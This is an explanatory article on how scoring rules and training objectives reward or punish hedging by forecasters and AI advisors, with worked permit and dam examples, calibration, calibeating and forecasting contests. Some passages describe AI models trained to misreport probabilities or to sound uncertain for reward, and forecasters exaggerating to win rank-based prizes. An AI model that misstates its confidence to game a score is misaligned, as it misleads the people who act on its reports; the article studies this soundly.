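# How training objectives shape an AI advisor's incentive to hedge or commit

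## What is a hedge, and how can a training objective reward one?

A hedge is a statement that signals less than full commitment to a claim. Weather forecasters hedge when they give rain a 30% chance, and doctors hedge when they call a lump "probably nothing". Both are advisors, people or systems that hold a belief about a question and report something to a listener, who then acts on the report. Most AI advisors are large language models, programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time, and they learn their hedging habits in training. A training objective is the formula or procedure that scores a model's outputs during training. It can score a qualified answer higher or lower than a plain one, depending on how developers write it. Meteorologists faced the same problem with human forecasters decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

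### Belief and report

Suppose a client asks whether the city will grant a building permit by March. After looking at the application and the planning office's backlog, the advisor thinks there is a 70% chance that it will. That 70% is the advisor's belief. The report is whatever the advisor tells the client, and it can take five forms.

| Kind of report | What the advisor tells the client | What the client can do with it |
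|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | "The city will grant the permit by March." | Plan as if the permit were certain, and set nothing aside for a delay |
| Probability | "There is a 70% chance of a permit by March." | Compare 70% with the odds the client needs before spending money |
| Softening word | "The city will probably grant it by March." | Lean towards going ahead, while guessing how strong "probably" is |
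| Vague statement | "Permit times vary, and a lot depends on the planning office." | Very little, since the reply fits a permit in February and a refusal equally well |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether it will come by March." | Ask someone else, without learning that the advisor leans towards yes |

Giving the number is useful when clients have different sums at stake. Suppose a client can book builders now or wait. If the client books and the permit doesn't arrive by March, the client loses a $4,000 deposit. If the client waits and the permit does arrive, late booking costs an extra $6,000. Given the advisor's 70% belief that the permit will arrive, booking now loses 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200 on average and waiting loses 0.7 × $6,000 = $4,200, so the client should book. A second client stands to lose a $7,500 deposit by booking now, or to pay an extra $2,500 by booking late. This client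 should book only if the permit's chance of arriving is above 75%, and so should wait. Both clients can make the right decision if the advisor says "70%". The flat claim would lead the second client to make a bad bet, and "probably" would leave that client unsure whether the advisor meant more or less than 75%.

Readers differ in how they interpret such words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a method that treats the average of people's confidence ratings as the true meaning of a hedged sentence, and lists this as a limitation because individuals vary substantially in how they interpret the same wording. A probability can also be imprecise, but the listener can see how imprecise it is. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, treat a rounded forecast as a range, so "20%", rounded to the nearest ten, covers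 15% to 25%. An advisor who told the client "between 60 and 80%" would lose some precision but still answer the first client's question.

### Two meanings of "hedging"

*Playing the score*, by the statistician Ian Jolliffe, describes hedging in the everyday sense as a gambler's practice of also betting on the opposite side to limit the loss. A hedged forecast in this sense leaves room for more than one outcome. Meteorologists who evaluate forecasts use the word differently, following a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and E. S. Epstein. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, uses q for the probability a forecaster believes an event has and p for the probability the forecaster issues. The forecaster is hedging whenever p differs from q.

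Jolliffe recounts that Murphy and Epstein quoted two reasonable-sounding positions. The first is that a forecaster's probabilities should express the forecaster's true beliefs. The second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that one can and should expect a forecaster judged by a scoring system to hedge for the best score. Jolliffe points out that the two are compatible if evaluators use only scores that hedging cannot improve.

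From here on, "hedge" has its everyday sense, and "misreport" means to state a probability that differs from one's belief. If the permit advisor believes the probability is 70% and says so, it hedges and reports honestly. If it answers "95%", it sounds confident but misreports. If it answers "50%", it both hedges and misreports, and a listener could easily take the answer for modesty.

Even a flat claim is a kind of misreport if "yes" means 100%. According to *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, forecasters almost always think in probabilities when they read a weather map, so a forecaster who issues a plain "rain" has left the probability out. Jolliffe points out that such a forecaster always "hedges" in the meteorologists' sense but does the opposite in the everyday sense, because the forecast is more definite than the belief. This need not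 be dishonest, since a client who asks for a yes or a no knows that the answer will leave out the odds.

### What makes a report good

A report can match the advisor's belief and still be poor advice. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecaster's judgment and the forecast, quality is the match between the forecast and the outcome, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. A forecast can easily have one without another. For example, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification* describes a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as having high quality but little value. Misreporting is a failure of consistency, and an outsider cannot observe it directly because the advisor's belief is private.

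Quality is easier to check, but only over many reports. If the city denies the permit, that doesn't show that the advisor who said "70%" was wrong, since events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. Over a few hundred permits, we can check the advisor's calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. This is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the advisor is well calibrated, about 70% of the permits given a 70% chance should be approved.

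Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If the city grants 70% of all applications on time, an advisor who answers "70%" to every client is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one application from another. That advisor lacks resolution, which is how far the stated probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. A better advisor might say 95% for kitchen extensions and 20% for work on a protected building, and the city would grant about those shares on time. According to JWGFVR, a forecast system has resolution if it sorts one kind of outcome from another, even when its probabilities are wrong.

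Good calibration doesn't prove that an advisor is sincere. An overconfident advisor might assign a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. If it reports 70% for each of them, its reports are calibrated but misstate what it believes.

### What counts as a model's belief

The word "belief" is harder to justify for a language model than for a person, so researchers have to choose something measurable to stand in for it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used the model's agreement with itself. They asked the model the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that contradicted the first. If three in ten contradict "the permit will come by March", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The measure wrongly treats consistent mistakes as a sign of confidence, but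 it gives a number to compare with the model's wording.

Liu and Cohan then tested whether 13 models use each hedging word at a consistent level of confidence, even if a human reader would assume a different level. For each model and each of 11 sets of questions, they averaged the confidence behind every sentence containing a given word. These averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences from the same set with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they were applied to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models ranked the words in roughly the same order across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A listener may therefore learn something from whether such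 a model hedged, but rather little from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly".

The way a model is asked to answer also changes how certain it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 450 short reasoning problems. In one type, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the clues rule out either two boxes or only one. In the 300 problems where the clues left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in its own words, 27% when the instructions included "I don't know" as an option, and 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

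Mazzaccara and colleagues also found 20 features, or patterns of activity inside the network, that push the model towards uncertain wording. Amplifying them corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident sentences. It also turned 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers into "I don't know", which suggests that softer wording and abstention partly share an internal signal. But only 1 of 241 confidence scores dropped below 5. Part of the gap between the scores and the other responses may come from the prompt, which asked for confidence in "the answer" without first asking for an answer, so a 5 could mean full confidence that the clues settle nothing. The study also tested only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, on identical problems, the model looked fairly cautious or wildly overconfident depending on the kind of report the researchers requested.

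### Expected score and incentive

An objective bears on all this through the expected score: the average score a report would earn if each outcome came up as often as the advisor believes it will. Jolliffe and Stephenson write it as

S(p, q) = (1 − q) · S₀(p) + q · S₁(p)

where S₁(p) is the score for stating p when the event happens and S₀(p) the score when it does not. The weights come from the advisor's own belief q. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn against calling q the true probability, because another forecaster may hold a different one.

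Mitchell and Ferro apply the idea to a rule that looks fair at first sight. The penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower is better. For the permit:

- State 70%: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42
- State 100%: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

Under this rule, the advisor gets its best expected score by reporting 100% when it believes the probability is above 50%, and 0% when it believes the probability is below 50%. An advisor that maximizes its expected score therefore never reports 70%, even when that is its honest belief. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest report always has the best expected score. Log loss and the Brier score are the usual examples.

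Human forecasters can do this arithmetic, or learn the same lesson from their performance reviews. Leslie Colin of the US National Weather Service's Boise office complained in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy* that the service encouraged hedging by comparing its forecasters' temperature errors with those of automated guidance.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies, the objective scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Suppose the objective uses the distance penalty on a thousand questions, of which 700 turn out "yes". Replies that state 100% receive an average penalty of 0.30 and replies that state 70% receive 0.42, so the adjustments shift the model towards 100%. Saying that an objective "gives a model an incentive" means only that training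 produces such a shift, whether or not the model reasons about the score.

A human forecaster's expected score depends on their beliefs, whereas training averages over outcomes that actually occurred. If the events a model estimates to be 70% likely happen only 40% of the time, the distance penalty pushes its reports on them towards 0%.

Reward can also teach a model to sound uncertain, whether or not it is. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two reasons Anthropic's model Claude might express uncertainty about its own situation. Claude could produce the same sentences either because training penalised confident claims or because it had considered the reasons for uncertainty and agreed with them.

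### Where each objective enters

Developers usually train a language model in stages with different objectives. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or fragment in an enormous body of text. The objective is log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually follows. Log loss treats a written phrase such as "I'm 70% sure" as more text to predict and does not compare it with how often the model is right. Consistent with this, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the confidence scores models write out may imitate their training text and fail to reflect their actual uncertainty.

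The next stage is preference tuning, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or other models, compare replies and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score. For the permit question, the raters choose long before March, so the score depends on how the reply strikes them, not on what the city decides.

Written policy can enter at this stage too, when raters or grading models apply it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and calls vague answers meant to dodge controversy "epistemic cowardice". In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked for information without definitive advice on legal, medical and financial matters, plus a short disclaimer. Its examples rule out both a flat diagnosis for a user who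 gets dizzy on standing up and a reply to an investor that amounts to a disclaimer and some generalities. When policy requires a disclaimer on every medical question, listeners can't use it to judge how sure the model is of a particular answer, because it appears whether the model is 55% or 99% sure.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers scores a model by testing whether its answer is correct, for example with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code the model wrote. The simplest version is binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A developer who wants the model to express uncertainty can add a Brier-style term to the grader that scores the model's stated confidence, or a separate reward for abstaining.

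## How do log loss and the Brier score treat an advisor who hedges?

Under both log loss and the Brier score, an advisor that believes a permit has a 70% chance of arriving by March gets its best expected score by reporting 70%. Both scores therefore reward hedging when the advisor is unsure and penalise it otherwise. They penalise misreports by different amounts, and the difference is greatest near 0% and 100%, where most advice about disasters falls.

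### Why the honest report scores best

As before, q is the advisor's belief and p is the probability it reports. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

| Score | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |

If the advisor reports 70% and the permit arrives, its log loss (using the natural logarithm) is 0.357 and its Brier score is 0.09. If the permit doesn't arrive, those scores are 1.204 and 0.49. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and log loss to 1952 or earlier. Their version of the Brier score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier figure here but doesn't change which report is best.

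To find the best report under the Brier score, weight the two penalties by the advisor's belief and rearrange:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The advisor can't change the last term, which depends only on its belief. The term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the advisor does best by reporting its belief.

For log loss, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as the report changes is

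(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when the report p is below the belief q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the belief.

Absolute error, the distance penalty that made 100% the best report for a 70% belief, has no such low point. Its expected value, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at either 0% or 100% unless the belief is exactly 50%.

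Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Their example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which gives a point whenever the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs. An advisor who believes an outcome is 70% likely has the same expected score whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%, so this rule gives it no incentive to report its true belief.

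### What a misreport costs

For the permit, with a belief of 70%, the expected penalties are:

| Report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.300 |

Misstating a belief by 20 points in either direction raises an advisor's expected Brier score by 0.04. With log loss, if the advisor thinks the permit has a 70% chance, reporting 50% raises its expected loss by 0.08, and reporting 90% raises it by 0.15. If it thinks the chance is 30%, reporting 10% raises the loss more than reporting 50%. In general, when two reports miss the belief by the same amount, the one nearer 50% has the lower expected log loss.

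The choice between log loss and the Brier score matters when developers compare flawed advisors. Suppose one advisor says "50%" and another says "90%" about permits that the city grants 70% of the time. Their Brier scores tie on average, but the advisor who says "50%" has a better log loss. An advisor who says "70%" does better than both on either score, so log loss doesn't reward vagueness as such.

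Flat claims score badly under both rules if "yes" counts as 100%. The expected Brier score is 0.300, which an advisor could make up for on other questions. Under log loss, a single "yes" followed by a refusal makes the average loss infinite, however well the advisor does on other questions.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that connects these penalties to the people who use the forecast. Each listener has a threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. For the two clients deciding whether to book builders, the thresholds were 40% and 75%. If the advisor believes 70% but reports 90%, the first client books builders either way and loses nothing. The second client now books too, although booking costs that client 0.3 × $7,500 = $2,250 on average and waiting would cost 0.7 × $2,500 = $1,750.

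A misreport thus harms the listeners whose thresholds lie between the belief and the report. Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events adds up these losses over imagined listeners, and the rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%, so listeners who would act on a 1% risk count about 25 times as much as those who would act only once the risk reaches 50%.

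### Rare disasters

Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year but reports 0.1%. The town below might pay for an evacuation plan if the reported risk were 1% but not if it were 0.1%. The misreport raises the engineer's expected Brier score by 0.00008, the same amount as reporting 49.1% when the engineer believes 50%. It raises expected log loss by 0.014, nearly 90 times as much as reporting 49.1% instead of 50% would.

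If a dam has a 1% risk of failing, an engineer who calls it perfectly safe raises the expected Brier penalty only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Training or paying an advisor by Brier score alone therefore gives it very little reason to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. Log loss looks like the better choice if the advice is for people who insure dams.

A drawback of log loss is that a single surprise can decide which of two advisors has the better average, even if they performed alike on everything else. An advisor that gives an event one chance in 100,000 and then sees it happen has a log loss of 11.5, about as much as it would expect in total from honest 70% reports on 19 permits. Evaluators can prevent infinite penalties by barring reports below some floor, such as 0.1%. The worst possible penalty is then 6.9, but an advisor that believes a risk is one in a million has to overstate it a thousandfold.

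### When the advisor doubts its own estimate

The proofs so far assume that the advisor has a belief q and knows what it is. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, object that forecasters rarely have this certainty, because their models are imperfect and the world may change after the training data ends. In their view, a forecaster who might be wrong has to consider which kind of error the loss function penalizes less.

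For a yes-or-no question, the advisor can include this doubt in the probability it reports. Suppose its calculation gives 99%, but it thinks there is a 10% chance that the calculation is worthless, in which case it would put the probability at 50%. Its overall belief is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%. Reporting 94% minimises both its expected log loss and its expected Brier score. Log loss discourages ignoring the doubt more strongly, because reporting 99% instead would raise the expected log loss by 25% but the expected Brier score by only 4%.

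In their main results, Buchweitz and colleagues compare log loss with the continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss for forecasts of quantities, such as the number of days until the permit arrives. The forecaster has to report a range of possibilities, which can be too wide or too narrow. CRP loss adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, such as whether the permit will arrive by day 50, by day 51, and so on.

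Suppose waiting times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days. Two forecasters get the average right, but one states a standard deviation of 20 days and the other states 5. Log loss is 0.32 higher for the wide forecast than for a perfect one, and 0.81 higher for the narrow forecast. Under CRP loss, the wide forecast's excess over a perfect forecast is twice the narrow one's. So although CRP loss is built from Brier scores, which penalize equal errors in a single probability equally, it penalizes overconfidence about a quantity less than underconfidence.

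Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts. They used both losses to rank ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts placed two ranks higher under log loss than under CRP loss, while the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 ranks higher under CRP loss. An evaluator who picks a proper score is therefore also picking, perhaps unknowingly, which kind of imperfect forecaster will rank higher.

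Buchweitz and colleagues also show that a forecaster can score better by departing from what it learned in training. Suppose the standard deviation was 10 days in training, and is equally likely to double or halve afterwards. If the forecaster must report a bell curve, the best choice under log loss is a standard deviation of about 14.6 days. They call this "hedging a proper loss". The term seems inaccurate if the forecaster expects the change, because 10 days is then no longer its belief about the future. They acknowledge that a mixture of all the possible futures would still score best, but argue that a forecaster who doesn't know the mixture can still tell from the loss function in which direction to adjust its forecast.

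### Splitting the score into calibration and resolution

An average Brier score combines two things that a listener may want to know separately. To split them, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, one for each probability the advisor used. In each bin, let p be the stated probability and a the share of events that happened. Then, averaging over bins in proportion to their size,

average Brier score = average of (p − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

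The term (p − a)² is the calibration error, and a(1 − a) is the refinement score, which is low when the events in each bin mostly turned out the same way. Resolution is how much lower the refinement score is than it would be if every case were in one bin.

Suppose the city has decided 300 applications: 200 for kitchen extensions, of which it granted 190 on time, and 100 for protected buildings, of which it granted 20. The base rate is 210 out of 300, or 70%. Compare three advisors:

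| Advisor | Kitchen extensions | Protected buildings | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the base rate | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Sorts accurately | 95% | 20% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.299 |
| Sorts timidly | 80% | 40% | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.392 |

The base-rate advisor's perfect calibration doesn't make up for its lack of resolution. The timid advisor is less well calibrated because it understates the difference between the two kinds of application, but its Brier score is much better. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would hire the base-rate advisor, which is the worse of the two.

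The client with the 75% threshold always waits when using the base-rate advisor, at an average cost of $1,750. With the accurate advisor, the same client books for kitchen extensions and waits for protected buildings, which lowers the average cost to about $417.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits log loss into the same two parts. Refinement is the average entropy of the bins, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes within each bin are. Calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from stating p when the true share is a. In the table, the timid advisor's log loss of 0.392 is the sum of 0.299 for refinement and 0.093 for calibration error.

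### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

The base-rate advisor has to know the base rate. But in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can guarantee good calibration in the long run on any sequence of events, even one that an opponent has designed to make it fail.

The advisor has to randomise its forecasts. Suppose the planning office can predict the advisor's next forecast, and grants a permit when the forecast chance of approval is below 50% and refuses it otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 points. If the advisor draws its forecast at random, the office can know the probability of each forecast but not which one the advisor will give.

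Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could be nearly calibrated by calculating each event's probability, rounding it and reporting it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in such a game can do just as well without hearing the opponent's strategy first. A random forecasting method that works against every sequence must therefore exist, though the proof doesn't give a practical way to construct it.

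*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple procedure for yes-or-no events. The advisor forecasts only in round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each number it keeps a running gap, which is the count of approvals that followed that forecast minus the count the forecast implied. A positive gap means the forecast has been too low so far, and a negative gap means it has been too high.

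Suppose the advisor has said "60%" 50 times, and the city granted 33 of those permits. There should have been 30, so the gap is +3. It has said "70%" 40 times and the city granted 27, when there should have been 28, so the gap is −1. The next forecast works as follows:

1. If any number has a gap of zero, the advisor announces it.
2. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower has a positive gap and the upper a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive.
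3. It picks between the two at random, with odds that make the average gap zero. Here it says "60%" with probability 1/4 and "70%" with probability 3/4, since 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.

We can see why this works by multiplying the gap at the chosen number by the new forecast error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. A positive product means the new error adds to the old ones, and a negative product means it offsets them. If the advisor always said "60%" here, an approval would give 3 × 0.4 = +1.2, so an office that wanted to make the advisor look bad would grant the permit. With the random choice, the average product is 0.075 whether the city grants or refuses the permit, so the office can't do any harm by choosing one over the other. The average is slightly above zero because the forecasts are spaced ten points apart.

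A slight variant uses the average error at each number instead of the running gap. It guarantees a long-run calibration error of at most half a step, or 5 percentage points with ten-point steps, even though the advisor never opens an application. Foster and Hart call the method "forecast-hedging", by analogy with hedging in finance, which gives the word a third sense. They say "backcasting" would describe it better than forecasting, because the advisor is only repairing its past record.

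The guarantee fails if the office decides after seeing the number the advisor drew, a limit that matters for published advice. Foster and Hart get around this by loosening the definition of calibration so that 69.9% and 70% count as almost the same forecast. Under the looser definition, a forecaster can guarantee calibration without randomising, even when people react to the announced number.

Calibration still has value. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose beliefs follow the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated, so poor calibration is a sign that something is wrong.

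Calibration also lets listeners take a number at face value. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. The company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, then lost money until the team stopped correcting for the old model's errors.

### Testing for expertise

A harder calibration test can catch some hedging, but a forecaster can still game it. Foster and Vohra discuss a sequence that repeats two refusals and two approvals forever. An advisor who always says "50%" is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered cases taken separately. A check on the cases that follow two refusals would catch this advisor, because an approval always comes next. But a forecaster can use the same sort of trick to satisfy any list of such checks that a computer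 could carry out.

Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Sandroni. It applies to any test that uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, returns a pass or a fail, and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster with no knowledge can use a randomized method to pass any such test with the same high probability, whatever happens. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster can treat it as a random draw from a set of known tests.

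In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart argue that evaluators who want to identify expertise should use the whole Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. The score's refinement part depends on how well the forecaster sorts cases, which the bookkeeping method above does not improve. The Brier score is not a pass-or-fail test, so Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the score alone can't show whether a forecaster is skilled. A score of 0.21 could come from an ignorant advisor, or from the best possible one if nothing in the applications predicts what the city will do. Evaluators therefore have to compare the forecaster with another on the same questions.

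The paper's title refers to beating a forecaster by the amount of its calibration error. A second forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the subject. Each time the timid advisor in the table says "80%", the second forecaster reports the share of permits the city has granted so far when the advisor said "80%". It does the same for "40%". These shares settle near 95% and 20%, respectively. The second forecaster's Brier score approaches 0.085, while the timid advisor's stays at 0.113.

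Chen and colleagues show that, for both log loss and the Brier score, the total excess penalty during correction grows at most in proportion to the number of distinct probabilities the original advisor uses, times the logarithm of the number of questions. No method can guarantee slower growth in general. Going from a thousand questions to a million roughly doubles this bound, so the excess per question becomes tiny. An advisor who uses a hundred different probabilities takes longer to correct than one who uses two.

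The same procedure gains the second forecaster nothing with the base-rate advisor, because the share after "70%" settles at 70%. A listener with a long record can correct for excessive caution if the advisor shades its numbers consistently, as the timid advisor does. But if the advisor gives strong and weak applications the same hedge, the listener can't use the record to tell them apart.

The choice of scoring rule can still change which advisor counts as the greater expert. Foster and Hart (2025) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster with vanishing calibration error under the Brier score also has it under every bounded proper rule. The proof doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded. Refinement doesn't carry over from one rule to another, even among bounded rules.

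Log loss and the Brier score can rank two perfectly calibrated advisors differently. Suppose a city grants half its permits. One advisor splits the applications into two equal groups and correctly gives one an 80% chance of approval and the other 20%. A second advisor correctly identifies 16% of the applications as certain approvals and 16% as certain refusals, and says 50% for the rest. The first has the better Brier score, 0.160 against 0.170, but the second has the better log loss, 0.471 against 0.500. Log loss rewards certainty more because it gives more weight to listeners whose thresholds for acting are near 0% or 100%.

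The two rules can also rank forecasts differently when a question has three or more possible answers. Log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the advisor spread the rest. Suppose the permit arrives in January. An advisor who gave January 50% and February 50% has a better log loss than one who gave January 45% and split the remainder evenly between February and March, but a worse Brier score (0.50 against 0.45, adding the squared gaps over all three months).

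J. Eric Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* criticizes the Brier score for this kind of ranking. It also finds that in many situations log loss is the least affected when the forecaster's utility is not linear in the score. By contrast, Selten's *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) lists four desirable properties that only the Brier score has, up to a change of scale. The choice probably has to depend on the listeners. Log loss fits better if many of them would act on a 1% risk, and the Brier score fits better if their thresholds for acting are spread across the range of probabilities and one surprise shouldn't outweigh a long record.

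## When can an advisor scored for accuracy still gain by misreporting?

Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor does best by reporting its true beliefs if it cares only about its expected score and can't influence what the evaluator scores. Many advisors don't meet both conditions. They may want to beat a rival, fear blame that the score doesn't measure, or give advice that determines which of their predictions anyone will check. Such an advisor can gain by misreporting even if the evaluator uses a proper rule such as log loss or the Brier score.

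### Prizes for rank

Forecasting contests usually add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how this can reward exaggeration. Suppose Ana and Ben compete to predict whether a city will grant a single permit. Ana believes the chance is 80% and Ben believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, Ana gets the better Brier score only if the city refuses the permit, so she sees a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the city grants it, which she thinks is 80% likely. The exaggeration makes her four times as likely to win, by her own estimate, and worsens her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.183.

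*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. Such forecasters typically gain by reporting probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. Listeners who take the reports at face value will then think a well-calibrated forecaster is overconfident, although listeners who know about the contest can correct for the exaggeration.

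*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds misreporting even when all contestants share the same belief and know it. Suppose ten advisors all believe a permit has a 70% chance of arriving. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. An advisor who says 71% while the others stay at 70% wins outright if the permit arrives, so its chance of the prize rises to 70%.

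Contestants have noticed that their honest forecast isn't always the entry most likely to win. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled each team's chances and what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A developer could create the same incentive by sampling several replies from a language model and reinforcing only the one with the best score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a reply of "100%" will outscore any lower estimate 70% of the time.

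Exaggeration can sometimes help the listener. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, because advisors with partly separate evidence are each too cautious on their own, and so is their average. But a listener can get the same benefit by averaging honest forecasts and moving the result away from 50%. The best methods of this kind consistently beat simple averages in practice.

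### Longer contests

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding more questions to a contest does not always make honesty the best strategy. Many contest organisers assume it does, because they expect luck to even out. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and always say 50%. The expert does better by reporting a number halfway between the truth and 50%.

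Suppose an expert and a rival compete for the lower total Brier score on nine independent events, and the expert correctly believes that each event has a 90% chance of happening. The rival says 50% every time, which scores 0.25 per event. If the expert says 90%, it wins as long as no more than two events fail to happen, which has a probability of 94.7%. If it says 70%, it still wins with three failures, and its chance of winning rises to 99.2%. Saying 70% worsens its expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 per event, but the score also varies less.

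The proof covers contests of any length above a minimum. With at least 32 events and true probabilities of 90%, reporting 70% beats any set of reports that stays within about 4 points of the truth, provided that the rivals also report close to their beliefs. However, the gain from misreporting shrinks as contests get longer. With 40 events, an honest expert beats the uninformed rival more than 99.9% of the time, so this large misreport gains almost nothing. An expert who puts even a little value on its average score would probably tell the truth.

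Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants scored with the Brier score will both report close to their beliefs if they are uncertain enough about each other's reports and about the outcomes, and if each thinks it has a roughly 20% to 80% chance of winning. Under these conditions, one more point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning wherever it comes from, so maximising the score also roughly maximises the chance of winning. Halving the guaranteed limit on misreporting takes about 16 times as many questions.

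These conditions are hard to meet in a long contest. Given enough questions, even a slightly better forecaster will get far ahead, so the contest is no longer close. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of all the others, who will probably have been lucky. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect good forecasters in a large field to keep exaggerating. They suggest organisers show less on the leaderboard during the contest, because contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most to gain from misreporting.

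### Repairing the contest

Organisers could replace the single prize with a payment to each forecaster equal to the difference between its own score and the average score of the others, as Kilgour and Gerchak propose in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Because a forecaster can't change the others' scores, it does best by maximising its own, which means reporting honestly.

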